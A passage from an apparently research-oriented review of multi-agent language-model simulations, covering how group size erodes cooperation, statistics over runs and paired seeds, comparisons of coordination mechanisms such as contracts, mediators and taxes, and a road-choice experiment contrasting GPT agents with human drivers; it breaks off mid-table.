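Welfare was much lower in the larger groups on either scale, but which game looks worst depends on the scale. In the public goods game, normalised efficiency equals the fraction of points that players contribute. If they contribute 4%, normalised efficiency is 4%, but the group's total is 1.04 points per player out of a possible 2, or 52% of the optimum. Of the three results for large groups, this is the lowest by normalised efficiency and the highest as a share of the optimum.

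The collective-risk result, a normalised efficiency of 23%, is slightly worse than if every player had contributed nothing. The bottom of the scale is the case where contributions fall one short of the threshold, so that all of them are wasted. In a group of 64, that gives a total of 33 points a round, and the best possible total is 160. If nobody contributed, the total would be 64 points, a normalised efficiency of 24%.

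Selfish users made up 81% to 91% of the population in the large groups. But the attitude users choose does not always predict welfare. When the researchers made users four times as sensitive to payoff differences, only 12% of users in the common-resource game with groups of four had the collective attitude, yet efficiency rose to 94%. Most users had adopted Gemini's selfish strategies, which do well in small groups of this game.

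Small groups remained more efficient than large ones when users were a quarter as sensitive to payoffs or four times as sensitive. Across the three games, efficiency ranged from 49% to 94% in groups of four and from 1% to 26% in groups of 64.

### Why small groups protect cooperation

Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperation survives in small groups because some of these groups happen to contain only cooperative users. These groups earn more, so other users copy their members. If half of all users are cooperative, a random group of four has a one in 16 chance of being entirely cooperative. For a group of 64, the chance is less than one in ten quintillion.

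Lucky groupings do not seem to be the whole explanation. They should matter less when each user's payoff is averaged over more games, but when the researchers raised the number of games per generation from four to 16, efficiency in groups of four fell by at most two percentage points.

Each player also has more influence in a small group. One typical collective strategy from Claude always contributes if at least half of its opponents contributed in the last round, but contributes only 70% of the time if between a quarter and a half of them did. With three opponents, one player who stops contributing can lower that fraction from two thirds to one third, which reduces the strategy's chance of contributing to 70%. With 63 opponents, one player changes the fraction by less than two percentage points, so the strategy usually won't respond.

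In the public goods game, the temptation not to contribute also grows. A player who contributes 1 point gets back 2/n of it, and so loses 0.50 points in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Part of the fall in welfare may come from this larger loss. A researcher could keep the loss constant by increasing the multiplier with group size, but cooperation would then be worth more to the group. Running both versions would show how much each change matters.

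Willis and colleagues present their results as a sign of risk, not a forecast. Their players have only two actions, cannot communicate and keep the same strategy throughout a game. The simulated users copy others based on payoff alone, whereas real users may stay with a familiar brand, avoid the trouble of switching or care about other things. The researchers also ran the copying process at only two group sizes, so their results show that size matters but not the size at which welfare starts to fall.

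### Gradual and sudden changes

Anyone who draws a curve through a few measurements assumes that behaviour changes gradually between them. Qian's experiment, published in July 2026, gives a reason to doubt this. Qian pre-registered the experiment, publishing the predictions and the rules for judging them before running it.

Twenty Claude Opus 4.8 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. A reward rose from zero at position 0 to a peak of 12g at position 12. Agents also received a bonus, γ, for choosing position 0 and a small reward for choosing the same position as their neighbours. Position 0 represented the behaviour that a regulator wants, and the reward at position 12 represented the temptation to do something else. Qian tried three values of g and three of γ, with eight runs for each combination.

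Contrary to the prediction of the theory under test, the agents' average distance from position 0 did not change smoothly as the incentives changed. In all 24 runs where the bonus was larger than the peak reward, every agent ended up at position 0. When the peak reward was much larger, the agents gathered at or near position 12.

When the bonus and the peak reward were closer, chance could decide the outcome. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven runs ended with average positions between 10 and 14.6, and one ended at 0.3. Raising the bonus to 6.5 did not help, but lowering the peak reward to 2.4 brought all agents to position 0 in all eight runs. Qian treats this last comparison as exploratory because the published rules did not cover it. A company that tried only the small bonus increase might wrongly conclude that bonuses do not work.

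The theory applies only if agents stay spread out, and in this experiment they never did, so the result does not refute it. There was also no smooth response in two earlier attempts with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In one, the incentives were too weak to stand out from random variation, and in the other, the agents did not react to them.

Qian did not vary the size of the population in the main test, so the test cannot show what happens as groups grow. The agents were also copies of one model with the same payoffs, so they were likely to all switch at the same point. Users who valued the bonus differently would switch at different points, and the population might then respond more gradually. Still, researchers cannot assume a smooth response without testing for one, whether they change an incentive or the number of users.

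### Counting runs, not agents

A run with 64 agents produces 64 payoffs but only one independent observation, because the agents affect one another. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a simulated computer network, where a run that handles a million packets is still one observation. The remedy is to summarise each run as a single number, such as total welfare, and do the statistics on those numbers.

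The error from ignoring this can be large. If the payoffs within a run have a correlation of r, then m agents give as much information about the average as

m/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent agents would. With 64 agents and a correlation of 0.5, this is about two. Twenty runs then contain the equivalent of 39 independent observations, not 1,280, and a confidence interval based on 1,280 would be almost six times too narrow. Adding more agents to each run barely helps.

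A study should report confidence intervals calculated over runs. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reported them for a simulated online forum, using 30 runs that differed only in their random seed. If 20 runs have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 4.7 points. Halving that margin takes roughly four times as many runs.

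When runs end in very different places, it is better to show every run and state how many ended each way than to report only an average. In Qian's example, the average position over the eight runs was 10.6, although one run ended near position 0. One run in eight is also weak evidence about how often this happens, since the 95% interval for the true rate is 0.3% to 53%.

Repeating a scenario shows how much its result varies by chance, but not whether the result holds in other scenarios. The intervals that Paliskara and colleagues report, for example, apply only to the scenarios they tested. To generalise further, a researcher needs more scenarios and should treat each one as an observation.

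### Pairing runs

A researcher comparing two arrangements can often get a more precise answer from the same number of runs by using the same seeds for both. Each pair of runs then has the same users, tasks and starting conditions, and the researcher analyses the difference within each pair. Huang and Xiao similarly copied each car rental market before introducing assistants.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out the benefit. With n pairs, the variance of the average difference is

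(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)/n,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two arrangements and ρ is the correlation between paired results. If both arrangements vary equally and ρ is 0.9, pairing gives the same precision as ten times as many unpaired runs. If ρ is zero it makes no difference, and if ρ is negative it makes the estimate less precise.

Sharma tested this in a simulated economy of 100 households, with and without a universal basic income, using 22 seeds. The income reduced wealth inequality by an estimated 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The 95% interval for the reduction was 0.027 to 0.052 with pairing. Without pairing, the same budget gave an interval from −0.018 to 0.097, which is too wide to show whether inequality fell.

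Pairing runs by seed may help less with language models, because the simulation's seed doesn't control the model's own randomness. Setting a model to always choose its most likely next token does not fully solve this. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the output can still depend on which other prompts the computer processes at the same time. Pairing therefore keeps the simulated world the same, but the agents' responses can still differ, so researchers should report the correlation they observe between paired runs.

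Using separate seeds for the users, the environment and the order of turns also helps. With a single seed, one extra random draw under one arrangement changes every later draw, so the two runs being compared no longer match.

### Choosing the sizes

Two group sizes are not enough to show how efficiency changes with group size. In the public goods game, efficiency was 65% in groups of four and 4% in groups of 64. A straight line between these points predicts 53% for groups of 16. If efficiency instead falls by the same amount each time the group doubles, the prediction is 35%. If cooperation collapses at some threshold, the true figure could be close to 65% or close to 4%.

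A sensible plan is to try at least four or five population sizes with a method that takes little compute, such as strategies written as code, then add more sizes wherever the result changes quickly. The researcher should state what stays fixed as the population grows. Putting ten times as many assistants on the same server tests crowding, so testing whether coordination is harder in a larger group requires ten times the server capacity as well.

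Full language-model agents can then play the same game at two or three of the sizes. If their results differ from the programs' results at 16 users, we have little reason to trust the programs' results at 1,000. Storing every model response, as Qian did, lets other researchers repeat the analysis without paying for the model again.

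## Comparing coordination mechanisms

A coordination mechanism is a rule, message, price or institution added to a setting to make separate assistants' choices fit together. Researchers have tested many, from group discussions to taxes, but the studies use different games, models and measures, so their results are hard to rank unless each comparison is itself fair.

### A fair comparison

A researcher comparing mechanisms should take five steps:

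1. Keep the users, the models and the random seeds the same, and change one rule at a time. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives every agent in a team the same model, so that nobody mistakes a difference in ability for an effect of the relationships between agents.
2. Include a placebo, which is a message of similar length and form with no useful content. Most mechanisms add text to the prompt, and irrelevant text alone can change what agents do.
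3. Subtract the mechanism's own costs, such as extra model calls, waiting time and fees that leave the group. Payments from one user to another are not a cost, because they cancel out in the total.
4. Check that each user would accept the mechanism. If some would do better by opting out, rerun the simulation without them.
5. Report the gains and losses of each group of users as well as the total.

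Researchers often skip the fourth step, even though it can reverse a ranking of mechanisms. Suppose ten users each pay for a fixed amount of computing time. Four usually have time left over, and six run short. This table uses invented numbers to show each user's welfare after subtracting the costs of running the mechanism.

| Mechanism | Each of the four with spare time | Each of the six who run short | Total |
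|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 48 |
| Taking turns at busy hours | 6 | 5 | 54 |
| Shared pool, everyone takes part | 5 | 7 | 62 |
| Shared pool after the four leave | 6 | 3.5 | 45 |

The pool looks best as long as everyone has to take part. But the four users with spare time get 5 inside the pool and 6 outside it, so they leave. The other six then have no spare time to share, and each still loses 0.5 to running the pool. The total drops to 45, which is worse than having no mechanism, and taking turns becomes the best choice.

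Transfers could make the pool better for everyone than taking turns. If each of the six gives 1 point and the four divide those points equally, the six end up with 6 each and the four with 6.5 each. The total is still 62.

### Discussion and rules in a shared fishery

Much of the research on communication uses GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so from a full lake each agent can take 10 tons a month without reducing the stock. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently.

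Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in this setting and in two others with the same mathematics, a pasture and a polluted river. Several models used up the resource in the first month. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all twelve months in 8 of 15 runs. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and about 62% of what they said was negotiation. These models are now far out of date, so the experiment's design is more useful than its survival rates.

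Survival is also a poor measure of welfare. If each agent took only 1 ton a month, the lake would survive all year but yield 60 tons, less than the 100 from emptying it in the first month. Fishing at the sustainable limit every month yields 600 tons, which Piatti and colleagues treat as the maximum, although agents could reach 650 by emptying the lake in the final month.

Piatti and colleagues also tested a prompt based on universalisation, the moral idea of asking what would happen if everyone did the same, and it significantly improved survival time. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) includes the wording, which tells agents that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The prompt therefore gives agents a calculated limit as well as a moral principle. Since Piatti and colleagues trace most failures to agents' inability to work out long-term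 effects, the limit alone might have helped as much. A control that stated the sustainable amount without mentioning everyone else would show which part of the prompt worked.

Agreements reached by discussion can be fragile. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit. The number of runs that survived fell from 8 of 15 to 5 of 15, a difference that could be due to chance. Efficiency, meaning the catch as a share of 600 tons, fell from 55% to 31%, a drop of about twice the baseline's margin of error. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

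In later research, agents can enforce their agreements. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery write rules and vote on them, and the simulation carries the rules out. Agents can fine one another for excessive catches, move resources between members or expel someone. When fish were abundant, this self-government raised the share of communities that survived with all their members by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the catch could not feed all five. Rules about sharing fish are then unlikely to keep everyone alive, so a study of severe scarcity should also count how many agents survive.

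### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four kinds of mechanism using the same models and games. They told each agent to maximise its own points. One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. The mechanisms can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players:

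- Repetition: the same two players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. If both cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good, steady cooperation earns an expected 2/0.2 = 10 points. Defecting at once earns 3 + 0.8/0.2 = 7.
- Reputation: players change partners every round but can see how their new partner behaved recently. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners behaved, which helps a player tell punishment from greed.
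- Mediator: players may hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan. For example, it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 points and refusing earns at most 1.
- Contract: players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a defector must pay a cooperating partner 1.5 points, cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. When both cooperate, nobody pays.

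The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, though repetition and reputation require enough future rounds. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't show which mechanism will work best in practice.

The experiment tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in every possible match-up. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played a three-person public goods game, a trust game about investing money with a partner, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers keep undercutting each other's prices. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

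| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
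| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Reputation was the least effective of the four mechanisms, and the fuller record made it even less effective. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. By contrast, an earlier experiment found that people tended to give more when reciprocity was indirect, so review systems designed for people may not work as well for assistants.

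Contracts had the highest average, but not every model gained from them. In the public goods game, they raised the average payoff from 1.02 to 1.44 points. Claude's average fell from 1.04 to 0.85, while the average for Qwen3-30B, a small open model, rose to 1.78. Full cooperation is worth only 1.5 points to each player, so Qwen must have received payments from others. Claude's result is very uncertain (±0.62). If the drop is real, a user with a Claude assistant would be better off without contracts, like the four users with spare computing time.

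Much of the difference between mechanisms came from weaker models. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator even when it was in their interest. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. Repetition, mediators and contracts then all scored 0.99 or higher, while the score without a mechanism fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The gaps between mechanisms in the table may therefore shrink as assistants improve, but some mechanism would still be needed.

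The scores include only points in the game, not the effort of proposing and voting. The comparison also lacks a placebo for these stages. Having agents propose and vote on a contract that changes no payoffs would help test whether discussing cooperation affects them more than the payments do.

### Taxes set by a planner

A tax changes what users gain from their choices without forbidding any of them. In Karten and colleagues' simulated economy, a language-model planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets, and 100 workers respond by changing their hours. The government returns the revenue in equal shares. Welfare is the sum of workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income, so a gain to a poor worker counts for more.

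The planner's tax rates produced 93% more welfare than the actual US federal rates. The paper's abstract states that the planner improves on rates based on a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, but the detailed results show the opposite. The schedule labelled "Saez" produced 114% more welfare than the US rates, and it also beat the planner in a simpler version with three brackets. The researchers found both Saez schedules by starting from the planner's solution and improving it. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that the planner found much better rates than the current ones, and that a further search nearby found better rates still.

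The percentages are less informative than the ranking because they depend on the utility scale's zero point and on an assumed penalty for dissatisfied workers. A language model judged whether each worker was satisfied with the taxes, and the researchers set the penalty so that rates one bracket out of line halved a worker's utility. Some of the 93% may come from avoiding this penalty.

Workers also needed time to adapt before the planner could judge a tax. With 8 steps between tax changes, the planner reached 62% of the highest welfare. With 128 steps it reached 90%, and doubling the interval to 256 brought no further improvement. But the researchers also lengthened the whole run from 310 steps to 6,000, so they changed two things at once. A better test would fix either the total number of steps or the number of tax changes, and its write-up would say which was fixed.

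Removing a sentence that told the planner to stay with the best rates found so far also cut its result from 85% to 63% of the maximum. Researchers who compare a planner with another mechanism should therefore try several versions of the planner's prompt, or they may reject taxes because of a badly written one.

### Changing how assistants select websites

Some mechanisms change how an assistant chooses among businesses. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replayed 9,771 real search requests in a simulated market of 100 websites. Each website submitted a short profile, and an assistant used these profiles to choose a few websites before it could see any documents. A tenth of the websites could rewrite their profiles each day to attract more citations.

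Rewriting harmed users because a website could get selected by claiming to cover topics that it covered poorly. For example, Academia.edu added a line recommending itself for requests about research and sustainability. The assistant then selected the site for a question about the history of golf tourism in Spain, although it had repeatedly selected the site for similar questions and not cited it.

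Guo and colleagues tested a mechanism with two parts. "Credit" adds to a website's profile evidence that the assistant has cited it for a similar request. "Withhold" removes a website if it has rewritten its profile and the assistant has selected it at least twice for similar requests but never cited it. In the golf example, this replaced Academia.edu with the Guardian. The table shows averages over 60 days, with quality on a standard scale from 0 to 100.

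| Condition | Quality of the selected websites | Exposure of the rewriting websites |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed profiles | 51.91 | 5.11 |
| Rewriting allowed | 50.66 | 7.60 |
| Rewriting with Withhold | 50.87 | 7.14 |
| Rewriting with Credit | 52.06 | 6.36 |
| Rewriting with both | 52.80 | 7.34 |

Rewriting increased those websites' exposure by almost half and lowered quality by 1.25 points. Together, the mechanism's two parts raised quality above its original level, while the websites kept most of their extra exposure. The rewriting also became more honest, with the share of unsupported claims falling by 43.8%. Simply giving the assistant all its past records would not have been enough, since this lowered quality from 51.0 to 46.1 in a shorter test.

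The researchers combined the two columns into one welfare score by choosing an exchange rate between them. They set the rate so that fixed profiles and unrestricted rewriting scored the same:

(51.91 − 50.66) / (7.60 − 5.11) = 0.50 points of quality per unit of exposure.

The full mechanism then scores (52.80 − 50.66) + 0.50 × (7.34 − 7.60) = 2.01 points above either. Rewriting does no net harm on this scale only because the researchers chose a rate at which the websites' gain exactly cancels the users' loss. The score also leaves out the other websites, which lost the exposure that the rewriting ones gained. If we count all websites, total exposure is constant, so only quality affects the comparison. The full mechanism still ranks first, and fixed profiles are clearly better than unrestricted rewriting.

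### Steering drivers with recommendations

A navigation app can recommend routes, but it cannot ban or tax a road. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, tested whether recommendations alone could improve traffic in the Braess network, where trips take 2 hours in equilibrium but could take 1.5. They simulated 100 to 900 drivers, using simple learning programs rather than language models, and ran each setting 40 times.

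Each driver program records how well every route has worked after each signal. If a driver has learned to take the shortcut after a red signal and the upper road after a blue one, the recommender can send blue to keep the driver off the shortcut. The recommender can also choose signals that make the driver underestimate how well the shortcut works. The signals have to vary over time, since a driver that always receives the same one behaves as if it had received none.

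Traffic came very close to the optimum with 93 possible signals, but with three it did about as well as with no signals. Random signals, which serve as a placebo, consistently did worse than no signals, so the content of the signals mattered. Researchers need to compare good signals with both random signals and no signals, because a comparison with random signals alone would have exaggerated the benefit here.

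This mechanism works because the drivers are imperfect learners. The shortcut is never slower for an individual driver, so a driver who understood the network would ignore the signal. Carissimo and colleagues cite a proof that recommendations cannot move rational drivers away from equilibrium in games like this one, where each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. Capable assistants might therefore be harder to steer than these simulated drivers.

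### The argument for mediation

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue that mediators should influence both which assistants people deploy and what those assistants then do. Choosing a model, prompt and set of tools is itself a game, because how well one assistant does depends on the others, and this game can be a social dilemma.

Their main example has two parties whose assistants negotiate a contract. Each party can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and Player 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices. These are three of the eight possible outcomes:

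| Designs | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap, with the tool (equilibrium) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both cheap, without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Both strong, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |

Player 2 adds the tool to gain 0.05, which lowers Player 1's payoff by 0.72. Banning the tool leads both players to the second row, which has the highest total payoff of the eight outcomes. Both players would prefer the third row to the original equilibrium, but the ban cannot keep them there because each would gain by switching to the cheap model.

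Payments are more flexible than bans, and a mediator may never have to make them. In another example, two parties must choose the same format for their assistants' messages. Player 1 prefers ordinary language and Player 2 prefers structured data. The players get 5 and 3 if both use ordinary language, 3 and 5 if both use structured data, and −2 each if their formats differ. In the equilibrium where both randomise, their formats differ about half the time and their expected total is only 1.83, compared with 8 when they match. The mediator can promise Player 1 a bonus of 6 for using ordinary language when Player 2 does not. Ordinary language is then Player 1's best choice whatever Player 2 does, so Player 2 chooses it too, and the mediator never pays the bonus.

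A mediator can solve the same problem more fairly by tossing a coin to choose a format and recommending it to both players. Neither player gains by ignoring the recommendation, and each gets 4 on average. With nine agents and two servers, a mediator could similarly tell seven agents privately to use the larger server and two to use the smaller one. Agents given distinct private numbers instead have to work out such a split themselves.

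Recommendations cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting remains each player's best choice whatever is recommended. Tewolde and colleagues point out that discussion without binding promises has the same limit. A researcher should therefore find out what causes a loss before choosing mechanisms to test. Recommendations can help when agents fail to coordinate, but reducing an equilibrium loss usually requires changing agents' payoffs or what they can commit to.

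Mediators can also choose what information to release. For example, a platform that knows what users want could give each developer a slightly different hint, so that the assistants suit users on average but do not all become alike.

### Control, knowledge and defection

Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some markets correct themselves and that a badly designed intervention can do harm. They argue for methods to identify when mediation is needed, not for mediation everywhere. Three other problems affect whether a mechanism that works in simulation would work for real users.

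Whoever controls a mediator may use it for their own benefit. Carissimo and colleagues warn that their recommender could steer drivers towards any goal, not only shorter trips. Voting does not fully prevent such abuse. When Karten and colleagues let three workers elect the tax planner, two of them kept choosing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. Most simulated commons cannot reveal this problem because all the agents have equal powers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces a simulation in which one agent has the right to take everything left in the shared pool. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that people should have a say in which values these institutions follow, since people bear the consequences.

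Mediators also need information they may not have. The driving recommender had access to everything each driver had learned, which its designers call unrealistic. Setting the promised bonus for ordinary language requires knowing the players' payoffs. If Player 1 actually valued a shared structured format at more than 4, a bonus of 6 would no longer guarantee the intended result. The website mechanism needs less information, since it relies on records of which websites the assistant selected and cited. A simulation can test this by giving the mediator noisy or outdated information and measuring how much of the benefit remains.

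Finally, agents or their users may reject a coordination mechanism. In the contract negotiation, banning the tool leaves Player 2 0.05 worse off, so Player 2 might move to a platform that allows it. A payment of 0.10 from Player 1 would leave both better off than before the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest requiring mediators to make nobody worse off, or penalising large losses to individuals. They also recommend that the model include outsiders affected by the mediation, such as the company that sells the tool.

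### Rankings across models and games

Some rankings of mechanisms are fairly stable. In all four dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues studied, repetition, mediators and contracts did much better than no mechanism, and repetition did better than reputation. Guo and colleagues found that their selection mechanism improved on unrestricted rewriting with three underlying models and in two further 60-day replays. The size of the effect varied more. Across the three 60-day runs, rewriting lowered quality by 0.4 to 1.25 points, and the mechanism then raised it by 1.4 to 2.1.

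The order of the best mechanisms depends on the game. Contracts were far ahead in the public goods game, almost level with mediators in the prisoner's dilemma, and behind both mediators and repetition in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also tested a stag hunt, in which players do best by cooperating as long as they expect their partner to do the same. There the order was almost reversed:

| Mechanism | Average payoff in the stag hunt (5 if everyone cooperates) |
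|---|---|
| Reputation, partner's record only | 4.96 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 4.89 |
| Repetition | 4.79 |
| Mediator | 4.71 |
| Contract | 4.33 |
| None | 3.67 |

Players in a stag hunt need reassurance more than incentives, and a partner's record can reassure them. Contracts seem to have confused the weaker models, since GPT-4o and Qwen averaged only 3.53 with contracts.

The best mechanism also depends on the model. Averaged over the four dilemmas, four of the six models earned their highest payoff with contracts, but Claude earned most with mediators and GPT-4o with repetition. A company that tested only its own assistant could therefore choose a mechanism that works less well in a mixed population.

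Communication had the least consistent results. It reduced overuse in GovSim, but among Claude Opus 5 agents, it helped with the shared compute budget but lowered success in the clinic. Adding a lead had similarly mixed results, while blocking group orders until agents had read their messages helped both models tested. Mechanisms that change what agents can do or gain may therefore be more dependable than those that only give them more to read. This pattern is tentative because no single study has compared the two kinds with the same users, models and tasks.

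## Testing whether simulated losses predict real ones

A welfare loss measured in a simulation is a prediction about deployed assistants, and researchers can test it in four ways. The weakest test is to check whether the simulation reproduces known results from experiments with people. A harder test is to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. A third test puts real people and assistants in the same setting. The strongest test is a field trial, in which assistants handle real goods, jobs or money.

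The first two tests mostly check the simulated people and provide little evidence about the assistants. A study needs them if it simulates users or claims that assistants do better or worse than people acting for themselves.

### Known results and new experiments

A simulation can match a known result for the wrong reasons, as in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. The paper recommends also checking whether agents reach their decisions as people do. Its human data came from one experiment, so it calls for the same comparison in other dilemmas and populations. Another problem is that the model may have read published results during training.

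Matching known results is especially weak support for a comparison of mechanisms, because the people in the old experiments never faced the new mechanism. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that developers mostly optimise role-playing agents to stay in character and give sensible reasons. An agent can do both without responding to incentives as a person would. Agents trained on human data may also generalise poorly to unfamiliar conditions, which a new policy usually creates.

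In *General Social Agents* (2025), researchers built agents around level-k reasoning, a theory in which players differ in how many steps ahead they think about one another. Months later, they created 883,320 new strategic games and used the agents to predict how people would play some of them. The agents predicted people's initial choices significantly better than an off-the-shelf model did. This is good evidence about first moves, but welfare losses from crowding often depend on how players react to one another over many rounds, which the test did not cover.

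### Two roads and one warning

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, compares agents alone, people alone and mixed groups in one game. Drivers choose between two identical roads. A road that carries a share p of the drivers takes 20 + 80p minutes, so the mean travel time is

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)².

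The mean is lowest, at 60 minutes, when each road carries half the drivers. This split is also an equilibrium, because with 25 of the 50 drivers on each road, a driver who switched would take 61.6 minutes. It is the only equilibrium unless drivers randomise, so without randomising the price of anarchy is 1.

The researchers placed 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning turned off, in this game for 60 rounds. Before each choice, an agent read about its own last five trips and a broadcast that went to everyone. There were four versions of the broadcast, with ten runs of each:

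| Daily broadcast | Mean travel time (minutes) | Multiple of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 1.60 |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 | 1.18 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 | 1.07 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 | 1.58 |

Drivers who tossed a coin every morning would have averaged 60.8 minutes.

The first and last rows have almost the same cost, but the agents behaved in opposite ways. Without a broadcast, nearly every agent changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. The warning predicted that drivers would switch roads, which discouraged the agents from switching. About 96% of them used the same road, and few ever left it. Most of the reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding.

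The costs match because of a simple identity. Let f be the share of drivers who choose the road that was less crowded the day before. The average travel time over many days is then

60 + 160 × [(average f − ½)² + variance of f].

The average of f was 0.96 without a broadcast and 0.04 with the warning. Both averages differ from one half by 0.46, which adds about 34 minutes.

Self-interest explains none of this loss. When 47 agents take one road and three take the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and an agent that switched alone would need only 26.4. Dividing the loss as in the server experiment supports the same conclusion. Of the 35 minutes lost, 0.8 comes from the failure to coordinate that would remain even if every agent chose at random with the same, best possible odds. The equilibrium loss is zero, and the rest comes from agents choosing badly for their own users. Adding yesterday's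 travel times to the warning lowered the mean only from 95 to 86 minutes, so missing information is not the main reason either.

All ten populations that kept receiving the warning were still crowded onto one road after 100 rounds. Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with travel times at round 31 of some new runs. Nearly the whole crowd then moved to the other road at once, and the mean travel time fell to between 67 and 74 minutes within a few rounds.

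Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all of them or none. In groups of 20 where the rest saw travel times, the mean travel time was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with everyone warned. About 70% of agents who saw travel times chose the less crowded road, compared with 4% of those who saw the warning. If 30% of agents are warned and both groups keep choosing at these rates, the overall share choosing that road is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 50%. This calculation gives roughly the right proportion to warn but underestimates crowding. With five of 20 agents warned, the predicted average share of drivers on the busier road is 53%, but the actual average was 64%.

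The researchers also ran simple learning programs that estimate each road's travel time from experience and favour the faster one. Showing these programs yesterday's times made their crowding much worse, but showing the GPT agents the same times reduced theirs. Anyone using the programs to predict the agents' behaviour would therefore have wrongly predicted that travel-time reports would worsen crowding. The programs also could not read the warning, so they treated the last two broadcasts in the table as identical.

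### The warning with other models

The warning raised the mean by only about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes with Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 30 minutes with GPT-5.4 mini. Claude and Gemini already tended to avoid the recommended road, and the warning strengthened this tendency. By the identity above, this added 12.5 minutes for Claude and 10.7 for Gemini, but their choices also varied less from day to day, which saved 9.8 and 5.4 minutes.

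Reasoning reduced the loss for GPT-5.4 mini without removing it. In five matched runs with the warning, the mean was 91.5 minutes without reasoning, 70.0 with low reasoning effort and 74.7 with medium effort.

The newer GPT-6 Luna did not continue this improvement. At its default medium effort, it crowded onto one road in all ten runs, with or without the warning. The mean was 92.4 minutes with the tip alone and 89.5 with the warning added. The tip had been the best of the four broadcasts for the older model, so an operator who chose it on that evidence would have lost almost all the benefit after changing models.

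### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20 for 40 rounds, with a bonus for shorter trips. Six groups saw yesterday's travel times and averaged 62.0 minutes. The other six saw the tip with the warning and averaged 61.8 minutes. Both averages are about what 20 drivers would get if they chose by coin toss. GPT-5.4 mini agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

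People probably avoided crowding because their habits differed. When shown the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the recommended road in fewer than a tenth of rounds. Among the 120 people who saw the same warning, 11 almost never took that road, nine almost always did, and the average was 51% of rounds. The researchers did not vary how much people's habits differed, so they could not confirm that these differences kept the roads balanced.

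In the last experiment, another 240 people shared the roads with agents in 24 groups of 20 drivers, with eight groups for each mix of people and agents. Everyone received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some drivers were AI agents but not how many. The first and last rows below come from the earlier, unmixed groups.

| Agents among 20 drivers | Mean for everyone (minutes) | Mean for people | Mean for agents |
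|---|---|---|---|
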